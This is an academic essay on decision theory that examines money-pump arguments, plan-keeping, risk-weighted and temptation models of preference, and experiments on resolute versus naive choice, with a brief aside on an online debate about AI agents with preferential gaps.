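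Gustafsson's full argument for continuity assumes completeness, transitivity and independence, and the candidate already violates transitivity. This doesn't help her, because the colleague's offer depends only on how she compares keeping her plan for certain with $20 less to running a tiny risk of breaking it.

### Choosing a plan and paying for it

Even if the candidate is certain to keep any plan she makes, she still has to choose one, and her circular preferences leave her with no best plan. The dean can exploit this too. Suppose she arrives without a plan, and he asks her to choose one before the dealing begins. He first offers her the plan to keep A, for $20. If she declines, he offers her the plan to get B. If she declines that as well, she can choose freely between the plan to get C and the plan to keep A.

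Since she will keep whichever plan she adopts, she is in effect choosing between contracts. She would choose C at the end, so she would take B before that, and so she pays $20 for the plan to keep A. Steadfastness can't help her, because she now keeps a plan in every outcome. She would need an earlier plan about which plan to adopt, but the dean could have started making offers earlier too. She is safe only if she already has a suitable plan when his first offer arrives, and her preferences don't explain why she would have that plan rather than a plan to get B or C.

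The dean could also charge her for planning, if he can tell whether she has a plan. Even a low charge is a problem for a candidate who minds breaking plans but takes no pleasure in keeping them. Suppose the charge is $10. With a plan she ends up with A and $10 less, and without one with A and $20 less, so she makes the plan and pays the $10. Yet she could have kept A for free by making no plan and refusing every offer. If the charge were $30, she would make no plan and go back to paying $20.

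A candidate who enjoys keeping plans might happily pay either charge. But if the enjoyment were worth $600 to her, she should also be willing to pay strangers for the chance to make and keep plans that serve no other purpose. It makes more sense for her to mind only breaking plans. She then has to plan before she meets the dean, when planning costs her nothing.

A steadfast agent may also keep a plan that no longer serves her. Suppose that after refusing B, the candidate learns that the university is about to cut full professors' pay, and swapping A for C is now worth $850 to her. If keeping her plan is worth $880, she still refuses the swap. The word "broken" in the description of an outcome covers abandoning a plan both on a whim and because of important news.

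She could avoid this by planning to refuse every offer *unless she learns something relevant*. Accepting C after the news would then be consistent with her plan. But if she planned to refuse every offer unless she preferred to accept it, the plan would be no use against the dean.

### Agents who do have a best plan

Steadfastness is more useful to agents who violate other axioms, because they may prefer one plan to all the rest. Gustafsson describes someone who violates independence by preferring $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but preferring a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million.

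Suppose she has a ticket with a one-in-three chance of winning $3 million. She has a two-in-three chance of getting through the first stage, and then an even chance of winning in the second. If she gets through the first, an exploiter will offer her $1 million for the ticket, and she knows she would accept. So the ticket in effect gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the original gamble. In Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump, she therefore pays a small sum at the start to keep the original gamble and avoid the later offer.

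Refusing both offers would have given her that gamble for free, and it is also the plan she prefers to all others. If she is steadfast enough, she has a good reason to make the plan and a motive to keep it.

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory permits preferences like these. Suppose a lottery offers either one prize or nothing, and getting nothing has a utility of 0. The agent values the lottery by multiplying the utility of the prize by r(p) instead of by its probability p, where the function r represents her attitude to risk. She has the preferences in Gustafsson's example if $1 million has a utility of 1, $3 million has a utility of 3, and r(1/3) = 0.2, r(1/2) = 0.3, r(2/3) = 0.5 and r(1) = 1.

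Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. A blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), explains how such a redescription works. It assigns utilities to a prize together with the act that led to it, so $3 million from a risky lottery is a different outcome from $3 million for certain. For the lotteries here, one multiplies the utility of the prize by r(p)/p and then takes the ordinary expectation:

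| Lottery | Buchak's calculation | Utility of the prize from this lottery | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 chance of $3 million | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1/2 × 1.8 = 0.9 |
| 2/3 chance of $1 million | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.75 | 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5 |
| 1/3 chance of $3 million | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 1.8 | 1/3 × 1.8 = 0.6 |

The post suggests that this makes psychological sense, because someone who dislikes risk values a large prize less if she was lucky to get it. Her choices between the lotteries are the same under both calculations. So this kind of success for expected utility theory gives her no reason to change her preferences, whereas a money-pump argument is supposed to show that they are irrational.

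The redescription also leaves open what she will do in the exploiter's tree. Finer outcomes protect her only if they still take account of the risk she has already survived. Suppose she has got through the first stage. If her outcomes record only the lottery she now faces, the certain million has a utility of 1 and her ticket has an expected utility of 0.9, so she would take the million. She foresees this and pays at the start. If her outcomes record the whole lottery from the outset, the million has a utility of only 0.75 and her ticket still has an expected utility of 0.9, so she refuses the million and pays nothing.

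Buchak objects to redescription because she thinks decision theory is about choosing means to ends, so utilities should belong to ends alone. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* replies that it isn't irrational to think a death worse if one caused it. We can still speak loosely of a prize's utility, meaning its utility when one gets it for certain. Buchak also worries that if each outcome belongs to only one act, its utility could be almost anything. The post avoids this by deriving each outcome's utility from the utility of getting the same prize for certain.

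Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that expected utility theory can't capture these preferences and that Pettigrew's arguments fail. Schwarz allows that for some purposes it may be more convenient to give utilities only to material goods and revise the expected utility rule, but he thinks it unfortunate that both projects are called "decision theory". The dispute about the candidate is also partly about labels, since the critic and the defender can agree about everything she would do and still disagree about which ranking to call her preferences.

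Elga and Gustafsson (2026) extend the money-pump argument to people who mind not knowing the chances in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. Suppose someone would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on there being life on other planets, and would rather bet on tails than on there being no such life. All four bets have the same prize. She is about to learn whether the coin lands heads and there is life, or lands tails and there isn't, as opposed to one of the other two combinations.

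If she learns that they match, the bets on heads and on life pay the same, and so do the bets on tails and on no life, so she has no reason to prefer either bet in each pair. If she learns that they don't match, heads pays exactly when "no life" does, and tails exactly when "life" does. She must then either stop preferring heads to life or reverse her other original preference and prefer "no life" to tails. She can therefore foresee that at least one of her two original preferences will disappear or reverse whatever she learns.

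To exploit her, Elga and Gustafsson start her off with a slightly worse version of the bet she will stop preferring. She prefers it to the alternative now, but she would swap once she learned whether the questions match. She therefore pays a small sum to avoid the information and the later choice, although she could have kept the bet for free by refusing to swap.

Like the woman with the lottery ticket, she has a best plan, which is to keep her bet whatever she learns. If her outcomes include whether she kept the plan, two bets that pay the same money no longer lead to the same outcome, so she need not be indifferent between them. The critic would then have to rely on Gustafsson's claim that caring about a plan for its own sake is irrational, and the new money pump gives that claim no further support.

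Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that inferring irrationality from exploitability takes further argument, including a proof that people with suitable preferences are safe from money pumps. A defender of steadfastness can add that if steadfast people with unorthodox preferences were also safe, avoiding exploitation would give nobody a reason to favor orthodox preferences over theirs.

### Deciding on a whole plan in advance

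An online debate about artificial agents raises the same issue. Some participants hope to build agents with preferential gaps, because they think such agents would be easier to shut down. Others expect these agents to fill in their gaps to avoid losing out.

In one example, an agent has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for an anchovy pizza, with no preference between the two. If it swaps, it can then trade the anchovy pizza for a pepperoni pizza, which it prefers to mushroom. If it swaps only for a pizza it prefers to the one it has, it keeps the mushroom pizza and never gets the pepperoni. Some participants argue that the agent would do better to commit in advance to accepting the anchovy pizza, and that this amounts to giving itself a preference.

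Their opponents reply that the agent can compare whole sequences of trades before it starts. It rejects any sequence whose result it ranks below another's, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. This rules out keeping the mushroom pizza, since pepperoni is available, but it doesn't require the agent to prefer anchovy to mushroom in general. If the agent isn't sure which trades it will be offered, it can treat the first swap as a lottery over what might follow.

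Critics of this reply suspect that the agent is still completing its preferences, only more slowly, because each choice restricts what it may choose later. Defenders answer that the agent's preferences would become complete only if it faced a wide enough range of choices, which might never happen.

In the debate over circular preferences, a sceptic asks for an agent that avoids a money pump by planning, keeps its original preferences, and can't be redescribed as having changed them. Someone like the candidate seems to qualify. In the Standard Money Pump, she turns down A− at the last offer if she has planned to keep B, but without a plan she would choose A− over B. No utility function over the contracts alone can rank B both above and below A−.

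The sceptics answer that an ordinary utility maximiser could have made any single sequence of choices. If we see the candidate swap twice and then keep B, we can suppose that she wanted B most. Elga and Gustafsson make a similar comparison with expected utility maximisers. They set aside some people for whom ambiguity only breaks ties, because the rational behaviour of these people matches that of some people who don't care about ambiguity.

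But reproducing one sequence of choices is a weak test. On Gustafsson's account, a preference is a disposition, so a description of the candidate's preferences also has to fit what she would choose without a plan. Finer outcomes can describe both choices if she prefers (B, kept) to (A−, broken) but prefers A− to B when she has no plan. Her preferences are still circular, though, so we can't describe her as having become an expected utility maximiser.

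An agent with preferential gaps can let its plan decide between options it doesn't rank, and it never has to act against a preference. It therefore doesn't need a preference for steadfastness strong enough to outweigh anything, whereas the candidate needs one worth more than $500 just to refuse the dean's last offer.

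## What choices can reveal about a preference for keeping plans

Suppose the candidate planned to keep contract A and then turns down contract C at the dean's last offer. An observer might conclude that a second-order preference for steadfastness overrode her preference for C, or equally that she ranks A with her plan kept above C with her plan broken. Her refusal fits both accounts, so he would need to see something else she does to tell which is right.

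### A single choice point

The dean could raise the salary in contract C until she accepts it. She would accept at the same salary whether her steadfastness belongs in her ranking of outcomes or is a separate preference with a finite weight. The dean would learn how much her plan is worth to her, but not which account is right. Watching her choose on a day when she has no plan wouldn't help either. She would take C, which shows that the plan makes a difference, but both accounts imply that.

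Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, makes the same point formally. He considers someone who ranks preferences only by the option each would lead a person to choose. As long as the available options stay the same, no behaviour distinguishes this ranking from an ordinary ranking of the options. Ji therefore varies the set of options, which economists call a *menu*. Choices between menus can reveal things that choices from a single menu can't.

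### Paying to shorten the menu

If someone cares only about what she ends up with, a menu is as good to her as the best option on it, so she would never pay to remove an option. But people do avoid restaurants and shops where they expect to be tempted. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) models this behaviour.

In their example, a woman decides in the morning where to have lunch. She would like to eat a vegetarian dish, but knows that at lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. The model gives each meal two utilities. Her commitment utility u measures how good the meal would be if it were the only one available, and her temptation utility v measures how strongly it tempts her. The value of a menu is

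U(menu) = max (u + v) − max v,

where each maximum runs over all the meals on the menu. At lunchtime she orders the meal with the highest u + v. The difference between the highest v on the menu and the v of the meal she orders is the cost of her self-control.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 1, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 5. If both are on the menu, she orders the vegetarian dish, because 11 is more than 9. But that menu is worth 11 − 5 = 6 to her, while a menu with just the vegetarian dish is worth 10. She would therefore give something up to go to a vegetarian restaurant, even though she would order the same dish in either place. If her craving were stronger, with v = 9 for the hamburger, she would order the hamburger, and the menu with both dishes would be worth 13 − 9 = 4. Choosing the vegetarian restaurant would then keep her from ordering the hamburger she would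 otherwise have.

Robert Strotz had explained such behaviour by supposing that people's preferences change over time, so the person choosing in the morning tries to constrain the person she will be at lunch. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, her preferences stay the same but cover menus as well as meals. When self-control is impossible, the two explanations predict the same behaviour but differ about her welfare. On Strotz's account, removing the hamburger benefits one of her selves at the expense of another, whereas on Gul and Pesendorfer's it makes her better off.

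Besides versions of the usual axioms, Gul and Pesendorfer's model requires a condition called Set Betweenness. If menu M is at least as good as menu N, then a menu combining them is no better than M and no worse than N. The idea is that an option someone turns down can only harm her, and that only the most tempting one does. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that the condition excludes plausible kinds of temptation. For instance, a dieter might cope with a menu that offers cake or with one that offers ice cream, but find a menu with both worse than either. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge such cases and set them aside to keep their model close to the standard one.

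The model doesn't describe steadfastness. In it, the hamburger tempts the woman equally whether or not she decided the day before to avoid it, and the formula has no term for such a decision. The model also can't represent the candidate's ranking of the contracts, which is circular, because the commitment utility puts all single options in one transitive order.

The candidate might still pay to shorten a menu. Suppose she has no plan and faces the Upfront Money Pump, in which she pays $20 at the start because she would accept C at the end. If the dean offered to withdraw C for $5, she should agree. She could then refuse his other offers and leave with A, having paid $5 instead of $20. She would pay to remove C only because she expects that she would otherwise accept it. If she were steadfast and had planned to refuse every offer, she would keep her $5. This test could distinguish a steadfast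 candidate from one who is only sophisticated, but it can't show whether a candidate's steadfastness is first-order or second-order.

### Ji's model of preferring a preference

In Ji's model, to prefer a preference is to prefer *behaving* as if one had it. A drinker might think it better to choose coffee when he could have beer than to choose beer when he could have coffee. He is ranking acts of choosing, which Ji writes as pairs (x, M), where x is the chosen option and M is the menu. An earlier version of the paper (Ji 2024) distinguishes such a ranking from a desire about one's desires. Someone who has decided not to kill may still wish he had no desire to kill. The preferences in Ji's model are therefore second-order in the looser sense, like a preference for steadfastness.

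Under his main axiom, Relativity, any two menus each contain an option such that choosing one is exactly as good as choosing the other. The idea is that people can choose well from a bad menu and badly from a good one. Suppose Amy wants a business partner who cares about money. One applicant once took $10 when he could have had nothing, and another took $20 when he could have had $30. The second ended up with more, but Amy has good reason to prefer the first. The options in the model include lotteries, so a person can also mix a good choice with a bad one to get something in between.

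Relativity implies that all choices from menus with one option are equally good. Someone who can only take a fortune has chosen no better than someone who can only take nothing. This would be absurd if the agent cared about what she got, so Ji begins by assuming that she doesn't. He also makes this assumption so that he can study people's concern for the act of choosing on its own. In nearly every real choice, people care about both the act and the outcome, and what they do is a compromise between the two.

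Together with versions of the standard axioms, Relativity leads to the formula

V(x, M) = v(x) − v(r(M)).

Here v measures how good each option is by the agent's ideals, and r(M) is a reference option against which she judges choices from M. Ji interprets a positive V as something like pride and a negative V as guilt or disappointment.

The choice of reference option matters a great deal. In one of Ji's examples, a parent values homework at 10, playing outside at 2 and watching television at 0. Bob can do homework or watch television, and does homework 55% of the time. Cindy can play outside or watch television, and always plays outside.

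| The parent's reference option | Value of Bob's choice | Value of Cindy's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The best on the child's menu | 5.5 − 10 = −4.5 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| The worst on the child's menu | 5.5 − 0 = 5.5 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

A parent rewards Cindy if they compare each choice with the best available option, and Bob if they compare it with the worst. Ji calls the first attitude pure paternalism and the second pure libertarianism.

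He also considers people whose attitude depends on how far their ideals conflict with what they expect of themselves. Suppose a man divides money between himself and a stranger. He can split it equally, with $5 each, or keep $6 and give the stranger $4. He expects to be selfish but thinks he ought to care about the stranger, so he is proud of choosing the equal split. If he could instead choose $6.25 each, he would, but he would feel no pride, because that option is best for both of them.

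In Ji's formula for such people, choosing the equal split over the selfish one gives one unit of pride, and choosing $6.25 each gives none. Suppose the man also cares about his own money, and a unit of pride is worth $1.50 to him. Without the third option, he takes the equal split, which is worth $5 + $1.50 = $6.50 to him. With it, he gets $6.25 and no pride. He would therefore pay up to 25 cents to remove the option he would otherwise take, even though it gives everyone more money than the equal split. Gul and Pesendorfer's model can't explain this, because in it nobody benefits from having an option she turns down.

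If someone really did this, it would be striking evidence that he cares about how he chooses. But Ji points out that the man gives up $6.25 for each of them by removing the third option, and he may feel responsible for that. Someone who cares about how he chooses may also care about how he chooses his menu, so the man might keep the third option even though he values the pride more than the money.

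Ji's other test avoids this problem. A person who cares only about money chooses who will give him a share, after seeing how several people divided money in the past. He should prefer someone who chose an equal split over a selfish one. In effect he ranks other people's preferences, and an experimenter could check whether his ranking satisfies the axioms. But he wants the other person to have those preferences only as a means to money, much as the candidate wants to be steadfast before she meets the dean. The test could therefore confirm the structure of Ji's theory without showing that anyone values a way of choosing for its own sake.

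### Separating the parts of a ranking

Later in the paper, Ji adds outcomes back in. The value of choosing x from M is then

u(x) + v(x) − v(r(M)),

where u measures how good the outcome is. An observer can in principle estimate these terms separately. Comparing menus with one option reveals u, because nobody is giving anything up. Choices from longer menus reveal u + v, and comparing the same choice from different menus shows how the reference option varies. Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, makes this separation part of his main result.

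Ji's method can show how much of the agent's overall preference comes from caring about how she chooses. It doesn't show that this concern stands outside her overall preference and overrides it, which is what the second-order approach needs evidence for. The terms add up to one number for each pair (x, M), and a critic can call each pair a finely described outcome. For example, "an equal split, when he could have kept more" is very close to what Sen called a comprehensive outcome.

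The formula also doesn't determine what v measures. Gul and Pesendorfer's model is a special case of Ji's, in which the reference option is the one with the highest v. But for the woman at lunch, v measures her craving for a hamburger rather than an ideal. The same choices between menus can reflect an urge she would rather not have or a standard she is proud to meet, so an observer who knows her choices still has to ask her what she was thinking.

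Ji's model doesn't describe steadfastness either, because the value of a choice depends on the option and the menu but not on an earlier plan. One could add the plan as a third element, but simply labelling outcomes "plan kept" would miss a distinction. Suppose the candidate plans to keep A, and the dean withdraws C before she can refuse it. She ends up with A as planned, but she hasn't turned anything down. She loses nothing if she values things going according to plan, but if she values *sticking* to her plan, she might even pay the dean to offer C again. An experimenter could look for this difference, though a suitably detailed description of her outcomes could include either concern.

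### Do people keep to their plans?

Experiments can at least test whether people behave as a resolute chooser would. An example by the economist Peter Hammond, which Lotito retells, shows why this is difficult. A man is thinking of trying a drug. He would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop, but he would rather never start than become an addict. He knows that once he starts, he will want to go on. A naive chooser starts and becomes an addict, a sophisticated chooser never starts, and a resolute chooser starts and then stops.

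Each of them ends up somewhere different, but the outcome alone may not tell an observer which one he is watching. A man who starts and then stops may never have become addicted. To call him resolute, the observer has to know that he stopped although he would otherwise have preferred to go on.

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated*, estimated such preferences from participants' choices. At a university laboratory in Rome, they gave each participant 27 problems, with €40 to allocate in each. In one problem, the participant divided the money between Left, which had a 60% chance of coming up, and Right, which had a 40% chance. She lost whatever she had put on the side that didn't come up. If Left came up, she divided what remained between two further options with chances of 70% and 30%. If Right came up, the chances were 60% and 40%. The experimenters then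 picked one of the 27 problems at random and paid her what she had won in it.

Hey and Panaccione assumed that participants weight chances unevenly, roughly as in Buchak's theory. Under this assumption, the types choose differently. Suppose a participant has logarithmic utility for money and Buchak's function is r(p) = p^1.5, which makes her cautious. At the outset, her best plan is to put €20.24 on Left and, if it comes up, to divide this into €10.89 and €9.35. But if she reconsiders after Left comes up and looks only at the remaining risk, she prefers €11.85 and €8.39. A resolute chooser keeps to the original division, and a naive one switches. A sophisticated chooser takes the later switch into account when she divides the €40.

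The experimenters classified most participants as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated, and few as naive or myopic. This is some evidence that people act as if they were keeping to a plan. But in this example the resolute and naive choices differ by less than €1, so the classification depends heavily on having the right model of people's attitudes to risk.

The experiment also doesn't show that the participants valued keeping their plans. The experimenters inferred what each participant's plan would have been instead of asking for it. A participant might have settled all the amounts at the start and entered them later without thinking again. Or she might have been like Machina's agent, who still takes past risks into account and so finds the original division best at every stage. Inertia is less likely, because the computer set the slider to a random position before each decision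 and the participant had to move it. Guilt about letting someone down is also unlikely, since nobody else's money was at stake.

Other experiments have produced different proportions. Hey and Lotito (2009), in *Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used people's valuations of decision problems as well as their choices. They found that most participants were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione consider their own design simpler and more informative, but it would be unwise to treat either set of results as a measure of how common resolute choice is.

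When people don't know the chances, changes in their beliefs can also explain why they keep to a plan. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* reports an experiment that sorts participants into resolute, naive and sophisticated types. It also tests whether they revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, and rejects this for more than half of them. Someone who revises her beliefs in another way may keep to her original choice because of what she now believes, not because she planned it.

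Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, also let people allocate money in two stages without knowing the chances. They paid only one of two groups according to its results, and they treated people who satisfy expected utility theory as a separate type. This is a useful precaution because such people aren't resisting anything when they carry out their plans.

A sharper experiment could change who makes the first decision. In one version the participant would make it herself, and in another the computer would make the same decision for her. The experimenter could also require her to compare her remaining options again before she chooses. If she would otherwise prefer to depart from the original division, the main explanations predict the following:

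| Why she keeps to the original division | If the computer made the first decision | If she has to compare the options again |
|---|---|---|
| She values keeping her own plan | She departs from it | She keeps to it |
| She takes past risks into account | She keeps to it | She keeps to it |
| She doesn't think again | She has no plan to fall back on, so she departs from it | She departs from it |

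If participants kept to their own decisions after comparing the options again, but not to the computer's, this would be good evidence that they care about their plans. But they might be doing so to avoid the discomfort of admitting a mistake. An experimenter could test this by making it obvious that the original decision was reasonable.

Even conclusive evidence that people value keeping their plans would not show that doing so is rational. Many people also violate independence in the Allais paradox, but defenders of the axiom need not give it up for that reason alone. Gustafsson could accept all these findings and still claim that a past decision gives no reason to prefer keeping to it. The findings matter more to a moderate Humean, who would have a reason to count plan-keeping as part of the outcomes for any participant who cared about it.
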